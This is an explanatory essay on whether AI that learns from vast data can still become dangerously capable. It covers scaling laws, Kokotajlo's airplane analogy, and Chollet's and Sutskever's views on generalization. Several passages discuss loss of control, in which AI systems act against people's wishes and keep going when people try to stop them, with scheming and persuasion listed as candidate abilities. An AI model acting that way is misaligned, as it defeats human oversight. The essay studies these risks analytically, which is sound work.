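# Whether AI That Needs Huge Amounts of Data Can Still Become Dangerously Capable

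## What the argument is about

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, including chatbots, coding agents, game-playing programs and the software in driverless cars. It usually needs far more examples or practice than a person does to reach the same skill. Some researchers take this as a sign that such systems will stay well short of catastrophic capabilities. Others see it mostly as an expense that large companies can afford.

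*Sample efficiency* is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone who picks up a card game in an evening is more sample-efficient than a program that needs a million hands. *Dangerous competence* is enough skill to cause large-scale harm, either through human misuse or through the system's own actions.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold what the network has learned. Nobody writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that the training procedure feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Each adjustment is small, so training takes a great many of them.

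Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model reads text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Its *loss* is the error that remains in its predictions. The *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

A later stage often uses *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score can come from human judges, the result of a game, or a *verifier*, which is an automatic check such as a proof checker or a software test suite. In *self-play*, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero did over millions of games. The system needs at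 least some chance of success at the start, because if it never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reward.

Two further techniques can get more capability from a given amount of learning. *Search* means examining many possible moves or answers before choosing one, which can turn a program that is mediocre at judging positions into a strong player. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the second need not repeat all of the first one's practice. Developers can also copy a model's weights exactly, because they are only numbers, and so spread the one-time cost of training over every copy and every later use, which economists call *amortization*.

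### The size of the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which fits the top of that range, but the bottom is about 50,000 times the human figure. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports training its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, about 160,000 times the human figure.

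Critics of the comparison object that a child also takes in years of sight, sound and touch, that evolution did some of the training in advance, and that a trained model can often learn a new idea from a few examples in a single conversation. Patel answers that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent despite receiving less sensory input, and that the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to store a pre-trained brain. The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubts that models learn so efficiently within a conversation.

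*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) also reports a more careful measurement, on a much smaller scale. Frank used vocabulary records for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and fitted a model in which an exponent, κ, describes how the value of experience changes with age. If κ is 1, each word a child hears contributes as much as the one before; if it is above 1, later words contribute more. The children's κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. Frank then trained small language models of an old type, GPT-2, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and found that their κ was around 1.

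So the children, unlike the models, became better learners over time. This makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to the models' late start. However, the evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, and a frontier model may not behave like a GPT-2 trained on speech to young children.

### Data, compute and generalization

People who call deep learning inefficient may mean that it needs too much data, that it needs too much compute, or that it generalizes poorly. Evidence for one of these complaints is often not evidence for another.

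The amounts of data and compute a system uses can vary separately. This is clearest in self-play, where the system needs no human games but uses a great deal of compute to generate its own. It is also true of language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. They therefore asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens (by coincidence, about Patel's figure for a human upbringing).

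With the usual recipe, too many passes over the same text or too large a network made the model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training text ever more closely but did worse on new text. Penalizing large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual helped, as did averaging the predictions of many separately trained models. The researchers estimated that the two changes together would match what the usual recipe could do with about five times as much data. More compute can therefore improve sample efficiency, but a factor of five is small compared with a gap of 50,000 or more.

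The exchange also has a limit. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million weights on repeated or paraphrased text and found that each recycled token was worth less, compared with a fresh one, as recycling went on. With D fresh tokens, the total value levelled off at the equivalent of D(1 + R\*) fresh tokens, where R\* is smaller for larger models and for models that already have plenty of data per weight.

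What about simply building a bigger network? Researchers summarise pre-training with a *scaling law*, a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Larger networks need less data to reach a given loss, but the size term, A/N^α, and the data term, B/D^β, are added together, so even an infinitely large network removes only the size term. Patel calculates that this would cut the data requirement about tenfold. A rough check gives the same answer. When a developer divides compute sensibly between size and data, the two terms are of similar magnitude, so removing one lets the other double without raising the total loss. With β near 0.3, the data term doubles when D falls to a tenth. Size alone does not close the gap under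 this law, though the law describes current training methods and could change with them.

*Generalization*, a separate matter, is how well a skill carries over to situations unlike those in training. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training data cover, and anything outside it is *out of distribution*. Many real tasks also have a *long tail*, a very large number of situations that are each rare but together common, such as the unusual things that turn up on a road.

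A system that needs a lot of data to learn a skill can still apply it well in new situations, while one that learns from little data can pick up a rule that works only in situations like its training. The two studies of data and compute mainly measured loss on unseen text from the same source as the training text. They therefore show gains in sample efficiency but leave open how the models would handle very unfamiliar problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI abilities as "jagged" because systems that do very well on hard benchmarks still struggled with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

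An AI's need for data affects its capability in one case, which is when it faces a new situation. Examples are scarce there by definition, so a learner that needs thousands of them has to rely on earlier learning carrying over. If it doesn't carry over, the learner is stuck. This is the main reason anyone would think that needing a lot of data limits what AI can do, rather than what it costs.

### The sceptical argument

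Put as barely as possible, the case for not worrying goes like this:

1. Present AI learns inefficiently, needing far more data or practice than people do.
2. Dangerous competence requires human-like efficiency in learning.
3. So AI of this kind will not become dangerous.

Few people state it so baldly. The best-known figure in the neighbourhood is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's AI chief. In remarks reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, LeCun contrasted AI with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, and concluded that the field is "missing something big". LeCun also regards large language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), and told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann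 LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that fears of extinction are wrong and destructive. (LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative, so there is a commercial stake here too.)

Beyond data, however, LeCun complains that current systems cannot predict what their actions will do. At Brown, LeCun added that acting without such predictions might itself be dangerous. That worry is different from the worry that an AI will outwit people, but it is in tension with step 3.

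Other sceptics draw conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability, rather than about danger. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists data efficiency among the things AGI still lacks. If that is right, AGI needs a breakthrough, but it doesn't follow that nothing short of AGI is dangerous. To show that, sceptics also need step 2.

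Step 1 is broadly true, whatever the exact size of the gap, and step 3 follows from the other two, so the argument depends on whether step 2 is true. The reasons to believe step 2 are that the world changes, opponents adapt, and no one can rehearse a seizure of power ten thousand times under realistic conditions. But step 2 is a claim about what competence *requires*, so one clear case of a dangerous skill acquired inefficiently is enough to refute it for skills of that sort. A cyberattack, for example, does the same harm even if the attacking program needed a million practice runs.

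### Narrow and broad danger

The phrase "skills of that sort" matters because dangerous competence can be narrow or broad, and step 2 may be true for only one of them.

Narrow dangerous competence is great skill in one harmful field, such as hacking or designing pathogens. A person can supply the goal and the judgement the AI lacks. Broad dangerous competence would let AI systems act against people's wishes across many fields at once and keep going when people try to stop them. The outcome is usually called *loss of control*, which means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

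*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. Risk tends to rise with each, and systems with all three are the hardest to control. A program that predicts how proteins fold is very capable in its domain but has little autonomy or generality. Training on huge amounts of data can clearly produce intelligence within a domain, but it is much less clear whether it can produce enough generality. Poor sample efficiency would limit generality most, because a system acting across the whole world will keep encountering situations for which no one collected data.

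Nobody knows how general an AI system would have to be to cause loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no consensus on which abilities it would need or how strong each would have to be. Candidates include persuasion, hacking, scheming and general research skill. Sceptics who are sure that human-like learning is also required are therefore claiming more than is known, as is anyone who is sure that it isn't.

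AI may also become dangerous before it is better than people at everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the problem as a gap between the consequential abilities of AI systems and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. On this view, weak oversight widens the gap just as strong AI does, and fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

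Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries, and much less because any one of them is clever. Grace uses this to cast doubt on a quick takeover by a few very intelligent machines, but it is also a reason to doubt step 2. If power comes mostly from shared knowledge, a system that absorbed that knowledge slowly and expensively might still have most of what makes people powerful. It would lack whatever people learn only by living and working among others, which could be a lot.

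### Three views

The *cost view* is that poor sample efficiency makes competence more expensive but does not cap it, because developers can produce practice material in bulk and amortize the cost. The *deficit view* is that poor sample efficiency is a symptom of poor generalization, which does cap competence. Its supporters can cite Patel's suspicion that recent progress came mostly from more and better data. A third view is that data-hungry systems could do enough AI research to build a successor that learns efficiently, so the limits of today's methods might last only until then.

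## The view that inefficiency is only a cost, and the airplane analogy

The best-developed case for the cost view is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), which compares brains to birds and AI to airplanes. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was writing about how soon "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The essay also bears on danger, because Kokotajlo thinks very strong research or persuasion tools could be momentous even if they were worse than people at much else.

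### Shorty and Longs

The essay begins with two parallel versions of an argument between two characters, Shorty and Longs. One is about AI today and the other is about flying machines in the late 1800s. In both, Shorty expects the technology soon and Longs expects it to take much longer.

Shorty's opening point is that brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks should be able to do what brains do. The Victorian Shorty reasons that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so a winged machine that paddles through the air should fly. Longs replies with a list of differences. Brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight, and a diagram of neurons and connection strengths may leave out chemistry that matters. Likewise, birds flap while machines have propellers, and a diagram of struts and motors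 leaves out feathers and the small eddies that a bird senses and corrects for. (The AI half of this list is a real objection, which Kokotajlo copied from a friend's comments on a draft.)

Shorty then says that a few key variables matter most. For flight, they are the engine's power and weight. For AI, they are the network's size and the length of its training, so Shorty expects the remaining details to take only a few years once developers can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Longs thinks nobody knows what the key variables are. Nobody can explain why brains learn from less data than artificial networks, just as nobody in the 1800s could explain how birds soared without flapping. Evolution needed billions of generations to produce either ability, and engineers may have to repeat something like that search.

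The Victorian Longs argument sounds sensible but was wrong, so anyone who makes the same argument about AI has to explain what is different this time.

### Engines and the date of flight

Kokotajlo guessed, before looking anything up, that power-to-weight ratio had been the limiting factor for powered flight. Partway through the first draft, he checked the Wright Flyer's engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for other early engines. The resulting graph shows the ratio rising over time, with powered flight arriving at about the point where engines matched birds. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which the airplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

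The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, most of the steam points use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the line for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo thinks better numbers would not change the result much. A bigger worry is that he chose the variable already knowing the outcome. One defender of the essay conceded in a later online discussion that the same forecast would have been far more impressive in 1890.

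Kokotajlo argues that this one variable matters so much because brute force makes a design problem easier. Given an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, even crude and wasteful aircraft can fly, so an inventor needs fewer good ideas to find a design that works. With AI, if a brain-sized network is not enough, developers can make it ten times larger, train it ten times longer and try again. He does not claim that brute force can make every bad design work, and he says that Leonardo's flying machine would have failed even with a vastly better engine.

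Kokotajlo illustrated this with a flawed example, a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity that was supposed to keep it upright without any clever engineering. Gravity acts through the centre of gravity, so it exerts no turning force about that point, and the rotors' thrust tilts with the craft, so nothing pushes it back upright. In a review he later added to *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he still endorsed the essay but said the embarrassment had made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that AI is missing important insights. The mistake counts against him a little, because he chose the example to show that raw power can stand in for understanding.

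### Why the brain would look the same either way

Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo thinks human brains would still look the way they do now, because natural selection would have produced intricate and efficient brains anyway.

A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile and be harder to fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would provide more experience but also many more chances to be eaten, so it is safer for an animal to be born with some of its behaviour already in place. Evolution also needs almost nothing extra to produce refinements, because selection is already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations. And a blank-slate brain might be very capable but have no drive to reproduce, so much of the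 brain's inborn structure may be there to give it the right goals. Developers face different constraints. They can build a bigger data centre, and training a model for longer doesn't put its survival at risk.

The reasoning is easiest to check as a piece of probability. Call the hypothesis that transformative AI is near N, the hypothesis that it is far off F, and the observation that brains are efficient and mysterious E. Then

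odds of N over F after seeing E = odds before × P(E | N) / P(E | F)

If brains would look this way under either hypothesis, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Kokotajlo means this when he calls the brain's efficiency "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be hard to build.

The argument seems right that the brain's efficiency is no reason for comfort, but it applies less to facts about how AI learns. For example, Frank found that children get better at learning words as they go, while small language models did not. Sceptics can point to facts of this kind, which could well be likelier if AI is on the wrong track. Each one has to be assessed separately, by comparing how likely it would be if AI were on the wrong track with how likely it would be if AI were not.

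### The two-part test

Kokotajlo draws from this a test for any argument of the form "brains have property X, AI lacks it, and evolution took ages to produce it". The argument counts only if X is probably necessary for transformative AI and developers probably won't find a way to get X soon after they have the size and training time. The same test works for dangerous AI. Step 2 of the bare sceptical argument is the claim that dangerous competence requires human-like efficiency. This claim covers the first condition but not how soon anyone might achieve that efficiency.

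Kokotajlo applies the test to data efficiency. In the bad version of the argument, people learn from far less data than AI does, and a person who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled, so transformative AI must be far off. He replies that a bird as wasteful as an airplane would also be disabled and would probably die quickly, yet airplanes work fine.

How wasteful are they? For this he cites AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which compares two animals and nine machines. These are its middle estimates for five of them:

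| Flyer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (a model airplane that crossed the Atlantic) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |

The Wright Flyer flew even though it was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross at moving a given weight. By the same measure, a 747 is about four times less efficient than an albatross (two to eight, allowing for uncertainty) and about three times as efficient as a butterfly. But measured by distance per unit of energy, regardless of weight, the 747 is more than 100,000 times worse than the albatross. AI Impacts did not count the energy that albatrosses and butterflies take from moving air, which makes the animals look more efficient than they are. It treats the comparison as weak evidence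 because nobody designed these machines purely to save energy.

So the size of the gap depends on what one counts as the job, for AI too. A frontier model looks very inefficient if one counts all its training text against a single learner, but much less so if one spreads that text over the work that all its copies do.

### The argument he builds for his opponents

Kokotajlo then writes a better version of the sceptical case, drawing on an argument by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

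The first half of the argument is that AI must be data-efficient to be transformative. Some useful jobs, such as driving trucks or working in a call centre, come with plenty of data, but AI that did only those would not be transformative. It would have to do jobs more like running corporations, leading armies, designing chips and writing AI theory. A slow learner would need so much experience of such a job that the world would have changed and made its skills obsolete by the time it was good, or it would have made a lot of expensive mistakes on the way.

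The other half of the argument is that data efficiency is decades away. Researchers have wanted it for decades without achieving it. Larger networks learn from less data, but if the trend holds, even networks a few orders of magnitude larger would need more than people do. Using computers to search for a better learning method might work, but evolution's record suggests the search would be enormous. Nor is there an obvious reason why efficient learning should need a brain-sized network, so if nobody can make small networks learn efficiently, making them bigger shouldn't suddenly help.

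Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but says he doesn't yet believe it. He put the premises together because they would persuade him if true, but he hadn't checked them, and some looked false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally good case that flying machines needed birds' energy efficiency, or that learning to control one in the air would take many decades. Flying machines turned out not to need that efficiency, and control wasn't hard enough to take that long.

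The premise about larger networks has held up fairly well, since Patel calculates that size alone leaves most of the gap in place. The weaker premise is that a system can get good at running a corporation only by running corporations for a very long time. People need less time on the job because most of what they learned from years of reading, conversation and smaller projects carries over. If what an AI learns from text and practice problems carries over similarly, it needs far less experience of the job itself and the first half of the argument fails; otherwise, the first half is strong. Kokotajlo's analogy can't show whether an AI's learning carries over, because airplanes don't learn.

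### Earlier uses of the comparison

AI researchers had been comparing their field to aviation for decades, mostly to make a different point. *Artificial Intelligence: Building Birds out of Beer Cans*, a 1987 paper by Masoud Yazdani and Blay Whitby, used the comparison to argue against the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could amount to understanding. The paper proposed that AI researchers should look for general laws of intelligence that cover both people and machines, as aerodynamics covers birds and aircraft.

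In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford used the airplane analogy to criticize the goal of building a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. Early aircraft designers attached beaks and flapping wings to their machines, which was reasonable when nobody knew which parts of a bird made it fly. In their account, progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on separate problems. The Wright brothers dealt with power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and pitch and yaw control one at a time.

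After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Deep Blue won a full match the next year, and McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, compared people who denied that the machine was thinking to someone who denies that airplanes fly because their wings stay still.

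None of this was about how soon AI would become powerful, or implied that a machine that wins by other means is generally intelligent. Hofstadter took the result to show that chess needs less thought than people had supposed. McDermott called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow: it could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. Hayes and Ford noted that aircraft fly at three times the speed of sound, but doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. Read this way, the airplane analogy fits narrow dangerous competence well, because a machine can greatly outdo the natural version at some things while never matching its versatility. The analogy supports the cost view less for broad dangerous competence, which depends on versatility.

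### How well the history of flight fits

The history is more complicated than the graph. In the 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright said people already knew how to build wings that would carry an engine and its operator, and engines light enough to drive them. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground nearly eight years earlier. The unsolved problem was how to balance and steer, and Wright thought everything else was minor by comparison.

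Events two years later bore this out. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, which Google Arts & Culture describes as the best ratio in the world until 1906. The Wrights' engine weighed 170 pounds and sustained 12 horsepower, or about 14 pounds per horsepower, according to *Note 28*, a technical note on a website about racing engines. Langley's last attempt failed on 8 December 1903, and the Wrights flew on 17 December. If the Wrights' engine roughly matched bird muscle in power per pound, Langley's had five or six times the power per pound needed. *Note 28* attributes Langley's crashes to a weak structure, and a biography from Monash University adds that he spent too much time on propulsion and not enough on the stresses the aircraft would bear.

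Kokotajlo can fairly reply that all this concerns who flew first. Engines became good enough in the 1890s, and someone solved control within about a decade. A forecaster in 1895 who had watched only the engines would have predicted the timing of flight well. A ten-year delay between having the raw power and having a working machine is not much comfort to anyone worried about AI.

In the discussion under the essay, Kokotajlo also made a stronger claim, that control itself gets easier as engines improve. The evidence for that is thinner. In 1914 pilots flew Langley's aircraft with an 80-horsepower engine and could turn it by only a few degrees, whereas the Wrights' second Flyer, with 18 horsepower, had made four full circuits of a field. One commenter distinguished two ways a better engine can help. It can substitute for insight by making poor designs good enough, or it can enable insight by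 letting inventors build and test things and learn from the results. Kokotajlo's case for brute force needs engines to do a good deal of substituting for insight, but in 1903 they seem mostly to have enabled it.

People also draw opposite lessons from the Wright brothers' success. Whitby's *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997) argues that the Wrights succeeded because they were careful scientists, while their rivals failed because they hurried to build aircraft on incomplete theory. Kokotajlo had heard a similar story, that the Wrights won by studying birds and running many quick experiments, but he reads the graph as showing that their methods affected only who flew first.

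The analogy has two further weaknesses as a forecast. First, people can agree on whether a machine has taken off and stayed up under control, but there is no such test for "transformative" or "dangerous", so it would be hard to say when the AI prediction had come true. Second, engineers could measure an engine's weight and power and compare them with a bird's, whereas Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague. The choice of definition matters a great deal. AI training passed a human lifetime long ago if measured in words, but a comparison of network size depends on how many artificial weights equal one connection in the brain, which nobody knows.

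### One case, and others that might differ

Flight is also just one case. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and says he would like to see a study of other attempts to engineer something nature had already produced. Commenters offered some examples that might support the opposite conclusion.

One commenter proposed nuclear fusion as a counterexample, since a Shorty could have said decades ago that temperature and pressure were the key variables and that controlling the hot gas was a detail. Kokotajlo granted at first that it might be one. Another commenter defended him, arguing that fusion does depend mainly on temperature, pressure and similar quantities, and that engineers haven't pushed them far enough yet. That commenter thought tiny self-replicating robots, the engineer's version of a living cell, were a harder case. Even a factory that could place every atom exactly might be nowhere near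 building one, because the difficulty is in knowing what to build. Kokotajlo said he didn't know enough about the subject to judge. A different reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, which suggests flight is the easier problem.

Kokotajlo's best answer was that brute force should work in AI whatever happened with airplanes. An AI system runs on a computer, so developers can use more compute to try more designs. Larger networks can also make up for other failings, including a need for lots of data. These two reasons support the view that inefficiency is only a cost better than the analogy does, though his critic doubted that automated search would find the important ideas without researchers to supply them.

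### Whether experience is for sale

An airline that flies inefficient planes can buy more fuel, and any suitable fuel will do for any route. The cost view depends on something similar being true of experience. In another thread, a commenter estimated how much experience and compute might be needed, starting from EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games to about human level from two hours of play. The commenter treated those two hours as roughly 1,000 short attempts, then supposed that a dangerous or transformative skill would also take 1,000 attempts, but that each would last 20,000 hours, twice what a person typically spends mastering anything. That makes 20 million hours, ten million times what EfficientZero had. The commenter guessed that by 2030 a rich developer could afford ten billion times as much compute as EfficientZero used, enough for the longer training and a network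 1,000 times larger.

The sum is crude, as the commenter admitted, but it shows how the cost view treats an apparent barrier as an expense. Another commenter objected that for some skills the right data don't exist at any price, which the sum doesn't account for. The internet holds many finished essays but hardly any record of how their writers worked out what to say, so a network trained on the essays may come to contain their insights without becoming able to reach new ones. Developers have since got around part of this by training models against verifiers, a method that rewards whatever reasoning led to a right answer, but many tasks have no verifier.

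The cost view also leaves out time. A simulated attempt can run as fast as the hardware allows, but 20,000 hours of running a real company takes more than two years. A developer could run 1,000 such attempts at once and still wait two years for the first results, by which time the market would have changed. This is Cotra's objection again, and extra compute does not remove it. The cost view is therefore most convincing for skills that a system can practise inside a computer. For other skills, it depends on what the system learned there carrying over.

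## The view that inefficiency reveals poor generalization

People who hold the deficit view think too little of what an AI learns carries over to new situations. They argue that a model wouldn't need so many examples if it learned something general from each one.

### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave this idea a formal basis in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet objected to judging a system by how well it performs a task, because developers can raise performance without making the system better at learning. They can build in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls *priors*, or supply more practice. ARC Prize, an organisation Chollet co-founded to run contests based on his work, warns that unlimited priors or data let developers "buy" skill and hide how well a system generalizes.

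Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In plain words, it is the rate at which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new things. The measure also gives credit for *generalization difficulty*, which is roughly how far the tasks are from anything the system has practised. Leaving out the technical machinery, which measures information by the length of computer programs, the definition comes to this:

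intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose programs A and B each solve 80% of a set of puzzles, and each began with 10 units of built-in knowledge. A practised on 990 units of material, much of it nearly identical to the puzzles, so their difficulty for A is only 0.1. B practised on 90 units that resembled the puzzles loosely, so their difficulty for B is 0.5. The units are invented, but the sums show how the measure works:

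A: 0.8 × 0.1 / (10 + 990) = 0.00008

B: 0.8 × 0.5 / (10 + 90) = 0.004

B is 50 times as intelligent as A by this measure, but someone who only wanted these puzzles solved could use either. If the puzzles were computer break-ins, A would be as dangerous as B to any computer like the ones it had practised on. B would be more dangerous only to unfamiliar computers, which it should learn to break into much sooner than A.

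In this view, efficiency and generality are linked partly by definition. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that a system that is more intelligent in Chollet's sense is automatically more general, because it can acquire a broader range of skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. ARC Prize goes further than Chollet's formula by defining AGI as a system that matches human learning efficiency.

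### Two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, put the deficit view more bluntly. In a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing".

Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but made silly mistakes at work. A user might ask a model to fix a bug, watch it introduce a second one, complain, and get the first one back. (That was a year ago, and coding models have improved a lot since.) He suspected that developers, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement learning tasks to resemble published tests. If models also generalize poorly, they would then do much better on those tests than in practical use.

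Sutskever compared two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. When Sutskever asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the student who practised less, and Sutskever agreed. He said models resemble the first student but are drilled even more heavily, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations.

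The comparison is persuasive, but the two students differ in talent as well as practice. The student who needed only 100 hours was presumably more able to begin with (Sutskever says this student has "it"), and the story gives no reason to think another 9,900 hours would have done any harm. It does show that a contest result is weaker evidence of general ability when heavy practice could explain it. A model's high score after intensive training may therefore be poor evidence of its other abilities, which would need direct testing.

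Patel then split the problem in two, saying that models need much more data than people and are harder to teach. Sutskever can train a junior researcher by talking through ideas and showing some code, whereas a model needs a specially built series of training tasks with checkable rewards. Patel wondered whether the two problems had a common cause.

On the teaching problem, Sutskever pointed to *value functions*, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it receives a score, which may take thousands of steps. A teenager learning to drive, by contrast, can tell almost at once that a turn went badly. But Sutskever added that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly. He therefore agrees with the cost view about value functions, and describes only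 generalization as "fundamental".

Sutskever also answered the objection that evolution gave people a head start. He argued that this might explain our skill at sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but it hardly explains our skill at mathematics or programming. Since people learn those well too, he thinks they may have "better machine learning, period". The argument has some force, although people could be reusing older abilities, such as spatial reasoning, when they do mathematics.

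Sutskever doesn't think any of this makes AI safe. He takes human learning as proof that a better method exists, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue its own ideas, so he has a commercial stake, as LeCun does. In the interview he said that the whole problem with AGI is its power. He also doesn't expect present methods to stall. The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

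### New experts for each skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel sees little sign that training has become more sample-efficient over the last few years. He argues that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. He counts reinforcement learning as part of that, because a verifier in effect selects good data from the model's own attempts.

The model must have some chance of succeeding at the start, so companies pay people to show it how. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He mentions job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft realistic reviews of company mergers. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.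 Patel calls the result "a billion grafts of carefully constructed examples sewn together".

This is a better argument for the deficit view than the total amount of training text. The network starts with nothing, which could explain why pre-training takes trillions of tokens. But the experts come in afterwards, when the model has already read more than any person could. Patel thinks the model still needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, which an educated adult does not. However, his evidence is the job listings and the billions of dollars a year that the data industry earns, and neither measures how many examples a new skill takes.

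Patel also cites as support a report by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can distil a leading model's data from its public answers but cannot see its training methods, so he argues that catching up would be harder if methods were driving progress. This evidence is suggestive at best, because methods also spread when engineers change employers and publish papers.

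### How much larger models would help

Patel's estimate that size alone would cut data needs about tenfold comes from the scaling law of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, then used the results to design one called Chinchilla, after which people usually name the formula. With their constants it is

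L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

with N for weights and D for training tokens, as before. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger network means less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out the best split by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. At that point

0.34 × (size term) = 0.28 × (data term)

so the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data term. Call the data term 1. Together the two add 1.82 to the loss that no model can avoid. An infinitely large network has no size term, so the data term can grow to 1.82 before the model does any worse than it did originally. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

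1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

which is Patel's "factor of ~10". For exponents α (size) and β (data), the saving is (1 + β/α)^(1/β), and the other constants cancel. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits both exponents at about 0.353, which gives a saving of about 7. With equal exponents, a saving of 50,000, the low end of the gap between models and people, would require exponents of about 0.064. No plausible refitting of the formula gets anywhere near that.

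A realistic increase in size saves less data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the brain learns from little data partly because it is so large. The essay puts the number of connections in the brain at about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in one of the largest AI models. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a network 15 times larger could perform as well with about a quarter of the text.

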